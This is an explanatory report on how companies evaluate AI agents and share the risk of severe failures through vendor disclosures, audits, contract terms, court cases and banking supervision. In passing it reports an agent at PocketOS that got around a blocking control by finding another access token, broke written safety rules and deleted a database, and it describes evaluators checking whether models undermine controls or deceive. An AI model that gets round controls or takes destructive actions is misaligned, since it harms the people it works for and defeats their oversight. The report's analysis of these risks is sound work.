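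Benchmark scores help buyers narrow down a list of models, but less than a single ranking suggests. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that rankings change substantially from one area of business to another, and warns that vendors may choose which results they supply. Independent scores have problems too. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on METR's judgement calls. Scores on standard tasks also don't measure how much damage a mistake would do.

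The pilot is the only item in the file that comes from the buyer's own setting. It is too short to measure how often severe failures happen, but if the team deliberately breaks something during the pilot, it can learn more about how bad such failures could get. Trout and colleagues call this chaos testing. For systems in which several agents work together, they suggest corrupting one agent's output to see whether the others contain the mistake. The retailer could do something similar in a copy of its systems by giving the agent a false refund policy on a Friday evening and seeing how much it pays out before anyone notices.

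### What 39 vendors disclosed to public agencies

Buyers can also ask vendors to describe their products in a standard form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly US state and local governments, has a factsheet with 23 open-ended questions about how an AI system works, what data went into it and how well it performs. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organisations have used it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* examines 39 completed factsheets and draws on about 20 hours of interviews with nine people at vendors and ten at public agencies. It also draws on coalition meetings that the researchers attended.

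Two of the researchers scored each factsheet from one to three on several topics, using a published guide to transparency, and settled disagreements by discussion. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score, while 22 got the lowest score on training data.

The results on performance were worse for estimating a failure rate. Of the 39 factsheets, 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Some of the others gave a figure without saying what the test involved, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so an agency couldn't repeat the test or compare two products. One vendor answered the performance question with the time its product saved, a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing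 time", which belongs in the business case as a benefit.

The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many of the factsheets in a searchable registry, and vendors saw them partly as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also feared that competitors would see anything they wrote, because public records laws can force agencies to release documents. Some didn't have the information, since a vendor that builds on another company's model often can't see that model's training data or inner workings.

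Agencies wanted different things from the factsheets. Some hoped to judge whether a system was good enough for their purpose, while a finance specialist at one city cared only about whether the product solved the problem. When the factsheets were too vague, agencies often relied on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates instead. These are firmer evidence, but they cover general practices rather than the product itself.

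The factsheets were more useful for starting conversations. Agency staff could ask what a vague answer meant, and one staff member described a vendor that shared more because it didn't feel the agency was trying to catch it out. The researchers advise agencies not to treat the form as a technical evaluation, and to combine it with independent audits, trials and tests. They also suggest that governments share their past experience with products with one another. This may be the most valuable suggestion for severe failures, because a hundred customers together see far more of a product's rare mistakes than one customer does in a pilot.

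The study is a limited guide for other buyers because its 39 vendors had chosen to complete a form that was often public, and most of those interviewed worked for small firms. A company buying privately can sign a confidentiality agreement, which should make vendors less worried about competitors, but vendors still couldn't disclose what they don't know about the underlying model.

Researchers have studied private buyers much less, and the evidence on them comes mostly from surveys and from firms that sell assurance. Sigman reports that large companies increasingly ask vendors about AI governance. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Delay can be a way of accounting for a possible loss, since the company gives up savings while it waits. But "errors" includes routine ones,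 so the survey doesn't show whether the leaders feared losing $20 million in a weekend or getting a stream of wrong answers. In another survey they cite, only one business in five reported having a mature way to govern autonomous agents, so many buyers may lack the staff to interpret even a good answer from a vendor.

### What independent evaluators could add

Outside auditors with access to a developer's confidential information could answer questions that neither a buyer nor a vendor can. Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Auditors would check the developer's safety claims and examine its systems and practices for risks, including the risk that a model takes harmful and irreversible actions, such as deleting critical files. Thousands of customers could then rely on one expert assessment instead of each doing a poor one.

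The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the next, they see more confidential information and examine more of the organisation. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

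Developers gave evaluators more access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's move but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

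The evaluators mostly investigate things a retailer would never think to ask about. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

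These checks are relevant to the part of the risk that no buyer can test, though they don't measure how often the retailer's agent will pay the wrong refund. If a model tended to get around controls that blocked its task, as the PocketOS agent did when it found another access token, every company using that model would be exposed, and most pilots would miss the problem. An evaluator who found the tendency before release could protect all of those companies, including those that never read the report.

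Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out companies that only deploy AI. They expect deployers to need a separate assessment of each system in its own setting, and argue that it would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. For now, a buyer who wants an assessment of a system in its own setting has to commission it. Banks are a partial exception, because their supervisors expect them to validate the models they buy.

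Payment is a problem for audits as well as certificates. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers have their own money at stake. A buyer can avoid part of the problem by hiring its own tester.

### When the vendor changes the model

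The file describes the product at one point in time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change models and the software around them, and users change their behaviour. They propose that each finding should state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when those conditions change. They also found that developers often update their systems without giving outside evaluators access to reassess them.

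A three-year certificate does not lapse in this way. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are better suited to changing products. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also check which version of the model the testers used.

Frequent changes also limit what the buyer can learn from its own experience. Suppose the travel company's vendor replaces the model every three months, so the agent handles about 50,000 cases on each version. A quarter with no severe failures shows only that the severe failure rate is below 3 in 50,000, which would still allow 12 a year, and the count starts again with the next version.

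The travel company does not have to repeat all its tests when the model changes. Its estimate of how often the agent tries to cancel too many bookings depends on the model, so each new version would need about 300,000 more clean replays. The 600 fake requests it sent to the booking system tested a fixed limit, and that result holds as long as nobody changes the limit or gives the agent another way into the system. Evidence for safeguards outside the model therefore lasts longer, an advantage that isn't apparent when the contract is signed.

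A buyer can ask the vendor for notice of changes and time to retest while still using the old version. This helps with planned replacements, but the vendor will eventually retire the old version, and a small adjustment may not count as a change that requires notice.

### When the vendor becomes unavailable

A vendor can also go out of business, suffer an outage or stop serving a customer for reasons unrelated to its product. For example, the US Defense Department has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. Checking Anthropic's security, certificates and benchmark scores would not have helped a customer foresee the political dispute,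 and a defence supplier that relied on Claude might have to replace a model that was working well.

For most buyers, losing a vendor would cost much less than a severe failure. The travel company's agent brings in about $1 million a year after routine errors, so the company would lose roughly $83,000 in a month without it. The loss would be much higher if the company had dismissed the staff who did this work, because nobody would be there to handle the 550 or so cases that arrive each day. A vendor check can't reveal how large the loss would be, because that depends on how many trained people the buyer has kept.

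The usual precaution is a backup model. Trout and colleagues note that AI model providers don't yet have the reliability record of the big cloud-computing companies, so a backup is likely to see some use. But switching to a backup is also a change of model, probably at a busy time and with little warning. If the travel company tested only its main model, an airport strike that overloaded the provider could leave an untested agent handling its bookings.

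## Who pays under the contract and the law

If a vendor check misses a danger, the contract determines how much of the loss the vendor shares. The standard terms of the largest AI vendors include no promise to pay for severe failures. With such a promise, a buyer could reasonably leave those failures out of its business case. The travel company pays $0.4 million a year in vendor fees for an agent that could cause a $30 million loss, and under the standard terms it would bear nearly all of that loss.

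### From "as is" to the liability cap

Business software contracts usually protect the vendor in several layers, and AI vendors have kept them.

A vendor's first protection is the warranty disclaimer, in which it declines to promise that the product works. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers get its services "as is", with no promise that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. To win damages under a contract, a customer normally has to show that the vendor broke a promise. If an AI agent cancels 40,000 of a travel company's bookings and the vendor never promised that it wouldn't, the company may have no contract claim.

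OpenAI goes slightly further in its services agreement, promising that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". That might help a buyer if a documented safety feature failed, but much less if every feature worked and the agent misunderstood a customer.

The next clause excludes consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from a failure, such as lost profits. Anthropic's list of excluded losses also covers lost data, lost goodwill and the cost of buying substitute goods or services. The travel company would argue that rebooking its customers was a direct cost of the failure, and the vendor would argue that it was an indirect cost or a purchase of substitutes. If the vendor won that argument, the travel company would recover nothing.

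The liability cap applies only to claims that pass both layers. Anthropic and OpenAI both cap liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an archived copy dated January 2026, has the same limit. Anthropic's cap also applies to negligence claims, even if Anthropic could have foreseen the loss. For the travel company, the cap is $0.4 million, or 1.3% of the $30 million.

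The cap also counts only fees already paid, so it is lowest just after launch, when the company knows least about its agent. If the mass cancellation happened three months after launch, the travel company could recover at most the roughly $0.1 million it had paid. Unfinished features have even lower limits. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* limit Google's liability to $25,000 for a feature it labels as a preview or beta.

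| When the $30 million loss happens | Most the vendor would owe | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| After a full year, cap of 12 months' fees | $400,000 | 1.3% |
| After three months, same cap | $100,000 | 0.3% |
| Any time, Google preview feature | $25,000 | 0.08% |

A customer can sometimes recover more than the cap. OpenAI lifts both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But gross negligence usually means an extreme lack of care, and a vendor probably hasn't been that careless just because its model makes a rare mistake. If OpenAI breaks its security commitments, for instance in a way that leaks a customer's data, the customer can claim for indirect losses such as lost profits, but still can't recover more than the cap of a year's fees.

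### Indemnities cover copyright, not cancelled holidays

The vendors are more generous with indemnities. If someone sues a customer for copyright infringement in Claude's output, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment, and its liability cap doesn't apply. OpenAI offers similar protection. Google Cloud covers claims over the output and the data Google used to train its models. Microsoft defends customers who keep its safety filters on and meet a few other conditions.

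These promises cover intellectual property claims, so none of the indemnities would apply if 40,000 travellers sued over their cancelled trips. The vendors' terms for agents put that risk on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state in a section on agents, "You are responsible for actions they take". Customers are also responsible for any transactions the agents make on their behalf, and for supervising the agents in a way that suits the possible consequences. Microsoft likewise makes customers responsible for the design, development and use of any agent they build with its AI services.

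Even the copyright protection is weaker for agents. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI covers claims that arise from combining its services with other companies' technology, and agents are useful mainly because they connect to other software. OpenAI also offers no indemnity for beta features. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reports that in June 2026 Microsoft removed its copyright commitment from Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, without announcing the change.

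Customers also indemnify vendors, which can cost them much more. Under OpenAI's services agreement, a customer that builds an application on OpenAI's models must cover third-party claims related to that application, and the cap doesn't limit this duty. If the travellers sued OpenAI instead of the travel company, OpenAI could try to recover the full amount from that company. Microsoft requires an unlimited indemnity for uses in which a failure could cause death, serious injury or physical damage, even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. A buyer that read only the cap might think the contract limited both sides' exposure and overlook the larger risk from its own indemnity.

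### How common these terms are

Large vendors' terms are easy to read online, but most companies also buy from smaller vendors. The best-known figures on these contracts come from TermScout, which rates and certifies contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts in TermScout's data with contracts for software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent online.

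| Term | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only a third of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, although the largest vendors advertise one.

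Liability caps are only slightly more common in AI contracts than in SaaS contracts. Most vendors already capped their liability before they sold AI, so a cap doesn't show that the vendor or the buyer has considered a severe AI failure. A buyer that signs a standard cap without discussing it has not factored that risk into the price. The contracts differ more in the vendors' promises, which AI vendors make less than half as often as SaaS vendors.

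Mack doesn't give the number of contracts in the sample or the size of the caps. The differences could partly reflect which vendors are in the data, since a young company selling a new product might promise little whether or not it used AI. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* adds that many contracts don't address AI-specific issues, and that it is hard to tell which side this omission favours.

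### What the law puts on the deployer

A cap in the vendor's contract limits what the travel company can recover from the vendor, but not what travellers can recover from the company, because travellers never signed that contract.

The best-known ruling on this concerns a small loss. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. When the airline refused the discount, Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

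The chatbot's mistake was routine, and a small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts. But the reasoning would apply equally to a mistake that an agent repeated. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 40,000 people and each won the C$651 in damages that Moffatt did, the airline would owe about C$26 million. In practice, most customers would never claim unless a lawyer or regulator combined their cases.

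In a California case, Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, says that screening software from Workday, a maker of human resources systems, discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. Unusually, Mobley sued the vendor, not the employers that turned him down. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court accepted that Workday could plausibly be the employers' legal agent, because they had handed it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

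In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over (Fisher Phillips, *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, 2025). Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to the next. The court rejected this objection, reasoning that Workday's use of its system to score, sort and rank applicants amounted to a single policy (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). Applicants to many employers can therefore join one lawsuit over one tool, which is the legal version of the insurer's problem with a shared model.

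Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs. The court's orders since early March have mostly concerned procedure. Bussing, an employment lawyer, summed up the 6 March order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually Did in Mobley v. Workday*. In the latest ruling, in June, the court denied most of Workday's request to dismiss parts of the newest complaint, and claims of race, disability and age discrimination survived, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

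If Mobley wins, vendors could owe money directly to people their software harms, and liability caps in their contracts with employers wouldn't limit those payments. Employers would still be liable for their own hiring decisions, and a vendor whose contract includes a broad enough customer indemnity could ask them to cover its share too.

### New rules in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to claim against vendors. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and, unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology is too complex for a claimant to explain. Manufacturers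 can't limit this liability by contract.

But the directive would do almost nothing for the travel company or the retailer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property used exclusively for work and data used professionally are excluded. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as mistaken refunds and cancelled bookings. It would not have covered PocketOS's bookings either, because they were business data. It could even increase a deployer's liability, because a company that sells a product under its own name, or substantially modifies one, can count as its manufacturer.

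The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties, backed by fines. Companies that deploy AI for purposes the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and assessing people's credit, must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties were originally set to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move the date to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

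A refund or booking agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the date and the fine are unlikely to matter to the retailer. The Act sorts systems mainly by their effect on people's safety and rights, so an agent that could quickly bankrupt its owner may still fall outside the strictest rules.

### The vendors' case for caps

Vendors have good reasons to cap their liability, and the first is price. Anthropic describes its limits on liability as "an essential basis of the bargain", meaning that it would not offer the same deal without them. In the travel company's case, with a 1% yearly chance of failure, a vendor that accepted the whole risk would have to raise its $0.4 million fee by 75% just to cover the expected loss. If it also charged extra for bearing the risk of a rare, very large loss, as an insurer would, the agent would barely be worth buying.

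Making the vendor liable shifts the loss to the vendor, which helps only if the vendor can prevent or absorb it more cheaply than the buyer. Often it can't, because the vendor of a general-purpose model sells the same service to companies that use it to write greeting cards and companies that use it to cancel flights, and may not know which customers do which. The buyer chooses what the agent can access and sets any limit on cancellations in the booking system.

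Like insurers, vendors also risk having to compensate many customers at once. If one flaw hit 1,000 travel companies, a cap of a year's fees would reduce the vendor's bill from $30 billion to at most $400 million, the total those customers paid it that year. When a vendor builds its agent on someone else's model, the model's developer also caps its liability to the vendor. Venable's *Considerations for Handling AI Licensing and Related Data in Tech Contracts* notes that prudent vendors check their agreements for the underlying AI before they offer it to customers. If the developer's cap is also a year's fees, a vendor that pays it $50,000 a year to serve the travel company could recover at most $50,000 of any payout.

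The argument about control is weaker than the one about price. Shelkey (2026), who leads a law firm's technology contracts practice, writes in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that software contracts that cap liability "made reasonable sense when AI was a passive capability" and a person made every important decision. Shelkey thinks they suit agents less well. The buyer sets an agent's permissions, but the vendor decides how the model behaves within them and can replace the model during the contract. At PocketOS, for example, the agent broke the company's written safety rules.

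A cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent such failures. If a vendor would pay 1.3% of the travel company's loss, the contract gives it little reason to spend money making that loss less likely. Its reputation gives it another reason, which is strong if the failure becomes public, but many failures don't.

### What buyers can negotiate

Some buyers pay more for better liability terms. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that customers can choose more expensive enterprise options with higher liability caps. Buyers who pay extra for a higher cap are factoring possible losses into their purchase.

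The extra protection may be too small to matter. The National Law Review advises buyers to set the cap as a multiple of the fees. Three times a year's fees would give the travel company $1.2 million, or 4% of its loss, and ten times would give it 13%. Covering the full $30 million would take a multiple of 75. Like a spending threshold, a multiple of fees doesn't reflect what the agent can reach. A dollar cap based on the largest loss the agent could cause would make more sense, if the vendor could pay it. A start-up might not have $30 million, so the buyer would also need to ask about the vendor's insurance.

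Shelkey reports that sophisticated customers want performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to outcomes, and that more deals now include commitments on accuracy. Vendors resist some of these terms, but Shelkey thinks the balance is slowly shifting toward customers where AI does critical work. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a maker of contract software, still lists accuracy warranties and liability for hallucinations among the terms the two sides dispute.

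Both accounts are mainly about buyers with lawyers and bargaining power. Business Law Today (2024) recommends pro-buyer terms for AI bought "at the enterprise level or at other material levels of spend". A retailer that buys a $560,000 agent from a large vendor might get a discount and minor changes to the wording. A small firm that clicks to accept gets the standard terms, which can change. Microsoft fixes its terms for the length of a subscription, except for new features. This helps customers because its *Summary of Changes* (2026) records four updates to its rules on responsible AI use between May and November. Anthropic's changes can take effect 30 days after it posts them.

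A buyer that can't get a higher cap may do better to ask for a control, such as human review. The National Law Review suggests that buyers request an indemnity for biased or inaccurate outputs and, if the vendor refuses, use the refusal to negotiate duties of this kind. For severe failures, these duties may be worth more than the indemnity. For example, the vendor might promise in writing to enforce the limit of 100 cancellations per request. If the limit works, the loss from one bad request stays well within the standard $0.4 million cap. If it fails, the travel company can claim that the vendor broke its promise, which it couldn't do under an "as is" contract. The cap would still apply, so the travel company would need to negotiate a higher one for this promise alone and rely on insurance for any remaining loss.

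The EU has model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, which its procurement specialists updated in 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version requires suppliers to run a risk management process, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. AI vendors' standard terms mostly lack such promises, and a supplier that broke one would be in breach of contract. But the clauses deliberately leave out liability, so a city that adopted them would still have to negotiate its own cap on liability.

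US federal agencies are better protected than private companies against open-ended indemnities. A private company has to notice such a term and negotiate it away. Federal law bars agencies from spending money that Congress hasn't approved, so they generally can't agree to open-ended indemnities, and a standard clause in federal contracts makes them unenforceable when they appear in a vendor's online terms. If the travel company were a federal agency, OpenAI could not make it pay an unlimited bill for the travellers' lawsuit.

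## What banking supervisors ask of banks that use AI

A bank that deploys an AI agent gets much the same liability cap from its vendor as a retailer or travel company, but its supervisors can also send examiners to inspect its records. Supervisors were writing about faulty models long before chatbots existed, and few industries have such detailed guidance on them. If outside pressure can make companies account for severe failures, the effect should be easiest to see in banking.

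The guidance deals with model risk, the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Until recently the models were mostly statistical, used to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default or how much a trading portfolio could lose in a day.

### The 2011 guidance and the losses behind it

In 1997 the New York derivatives business of Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi lost $83 million because its model had overvalued interest-rate options. In the financial crisis a decade later, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $18 billion on US mortgage securities in 2007 alone. UBS told shareholders that the losses were partly due to credit ratings and to risk measures that relied on a few calm years of data.

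In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Supervisors expected a bank to:

- keep an inventory of the models it used, was developing or had recently retired;
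- have people who had not built a model validate it, by checking its theory, data and results;
- make sure that those people had the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed, which supervisors called "effective challenge";
- monitor each model in use and review it at least once a year.

Effective challenge is the most relevant of these to severe failures. In the retailer's purchase, nearly everyone gets credit when the agent goes live. Effective challenge brings in someone who gains nothing from the launch and can delay it.

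JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, showed within a year how easily this can fail. In January 2012 it approved a new model for measuring the risk of a huge portfolio of credit derivatives that was breaching its risk limits. The new model roughly halved the measured risk. JPMorgan itself reported that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the business, that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The portfolio lost about $6.2 billion. JPMorgan had a validation policy, but its reviewers did not have enough influence to insist on a better model.

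This one case is weak evidence of how often the guidance worked, because when a validator stops a bad model, no loss follows and nobody writes a report about it.

### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter version. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. The new version keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge, but ties the effort a bank puts into each model to how much the model matters.

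Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to approve $5 billion of small-business loans. The model's inherent risk depends on its assumptions, its complexity and the quality of its data. Its materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank can measure by the size of the portfolio, here $5 billion. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and a model used to manage financial risk or meet a regulation ranks higher. The agencies want close oversight of material models, while for an immaterial one the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes in how staff use it.

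A bank can use its exposure to estimate what a model error would cost. If a model covering $5 billion of loans underestimates the default rate by one percentage point, and the bank loses 60 cents of each defaulted dollar, the error costs $30 million. But the agencies don't ask how likely an error of that size is, or how much the bank expects to lose from it.

Supervisors ask banks to consider model risk in aggregate as well as one model at a time. If ten models use the same house price forecast, an error in that forecast makes all ten wrong at once, which is accumulation risk within a single bank.

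The agencies also hold banks to a higher standard on vendors' models than most buyers set for themselves. Even if a vendor keeps its code and data secret, the agencies consider it important that the bank or an outside party validates the product and keeps comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. This is possible in lending, where thousands of borrowers repay or default, but not for the travel company's mass cancellation, which may never happen.

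Validation normally comes before first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model sooner, perhaps with limits. JPMorgan's traders might have sought this exception, since they would presumably have described their need as urgent.

In other respects the new guidance is weaker. It no longer calls for a yearly review, and the timing of validation now depends on the model. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a small fraction of the more than 4,000 US banks, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance.

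Examiners can still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" caused by poor management of model risk. But the OCC has limited this power as well. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the OCC will now issue a "matter requiring attention", its main form of written criticism, only for conduct that meets a listed standard. When the OCC and the FDIC proposed new standards in October 2025, they defined an unsafe or unsound practice mainly as one that had done material harm to a bank's finances or was likely to if it continued. The word "likely" fits tail risk poorly, because an agent with a 1% yearly chance of a disaster would have to run for 69 years before a disaster became more likely than not.

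Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee fears that limits on bank examiners will obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI, and wants regulators to scrap the limits.

### The footnote on generative AI and agents

The biggest gap in the April guidance is that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving." They say a bank's own risk management should decide what controls such systems need. The agencies' definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory. The guidance would therefore cover a home-pricing algorithm like Zillow's, but probably not Knight Capital's trading program.

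There is a reasonable case for the footnote. Validators mostly test a model by comparing its estimates with outcomes, but an agent that pays refunds takes actions, and there is no later figure to compare those with. Guidance that required this kind of testing for agents might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators have signalled that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks still have to face its risks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* illustrates the practical difficulty with a test of whether a bank could name the one person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

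In April the agencies promised to ask the public for information on model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They don't appear to have done so. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request. The list isn't conclusive, because it skips two bulletin numbers, one of them from the week after the promise, and another agency could have published the request separately.

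PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported that by October three top US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, whether they had agents in their cyber defences, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The last question is the one that bears on a bank's own agents. Much of the official worry is about criminals who use AI to attack banks, a risk that banks face whether or not they deploy AI. The regulators' questions also don't oblige banks to change anything.

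Officials disagree about whether AI supervision should be looser or stricter. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, with state attorneys general, who want Congress to tighten oversight. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, takes a middle position, arguing that examiners already have some tools to check that these systems operate safely.

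### The OCC's November framework for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announces a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI, including agents. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it to mean AI, including ordinary customer-service chatbots. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

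The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. For example, the OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. Forrester's 15% adjustment does not account for this difference.

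Suppose the bank with the lending model also has an agent that settles disputed card payments. It saves $1.2 million a year, and at worst it could send out $50 million over a weekend. Under the OCC's framework, an examiner would start with the agent's purpose. The bank may document what the agent is for, which systems it can access, what actions it can take and when a person should review or suspend it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors that could then determine the agent's risk class, including how reversible its actions are, how it affects customers and the bank's finances, how much it does without approval, and how wide its permissions are. The OCC gives an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers, and an agent that sends money out of the bank would presumably rank near the top.

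A high class could bring tighter limits on the agent's autonomy, more independent validation and closer human oversight. The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each action before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who watches and has the practical ability to step in. The two differ greatly in cost and protection. The PocketOS agent deleted its database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone on the loop to stop it. Someone watching the bank's agent would have a better chance if the $50 million went out in thousands of small payments and the bank had staff working that weekend.

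Morrison Foerster also notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. To assess its resilience, a bank may test how it would detect, contain and recover from a failure, which is similar to the chaos testing that Trout and colleagues recommend.

The OCC has a separate component on vendor risk and counts it as part of assurance, meaning evidence that the controls still work. Banks may also adapt their testing when they rely on a vendor's model that changes continuously, which is the travel company's situation, since its vendor replaces the model every quarter. Firmer rules on vendors may come from the guidance on third-party risk that the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the credit union regulator proposed in September. The agencies were still collecting comments on it in mid-November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies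 extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the OCC intends the framework for examiners only, that it creates no expectations for banks, and that banks need not use it to assess their own AI. Almost every verb in it is "may" or "could". But banks that know the examiners' questions will probably prepare answers, so the framework may have more influence than its wording suggests.

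### No separate risk appetite, and no total

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks therefore don't have to state how much AI risk their board is willing to accept (a "risk appetite"), although under the framework a board may choose to. The OCC also doesn't require banks to add up the risk across their different uses of AI.

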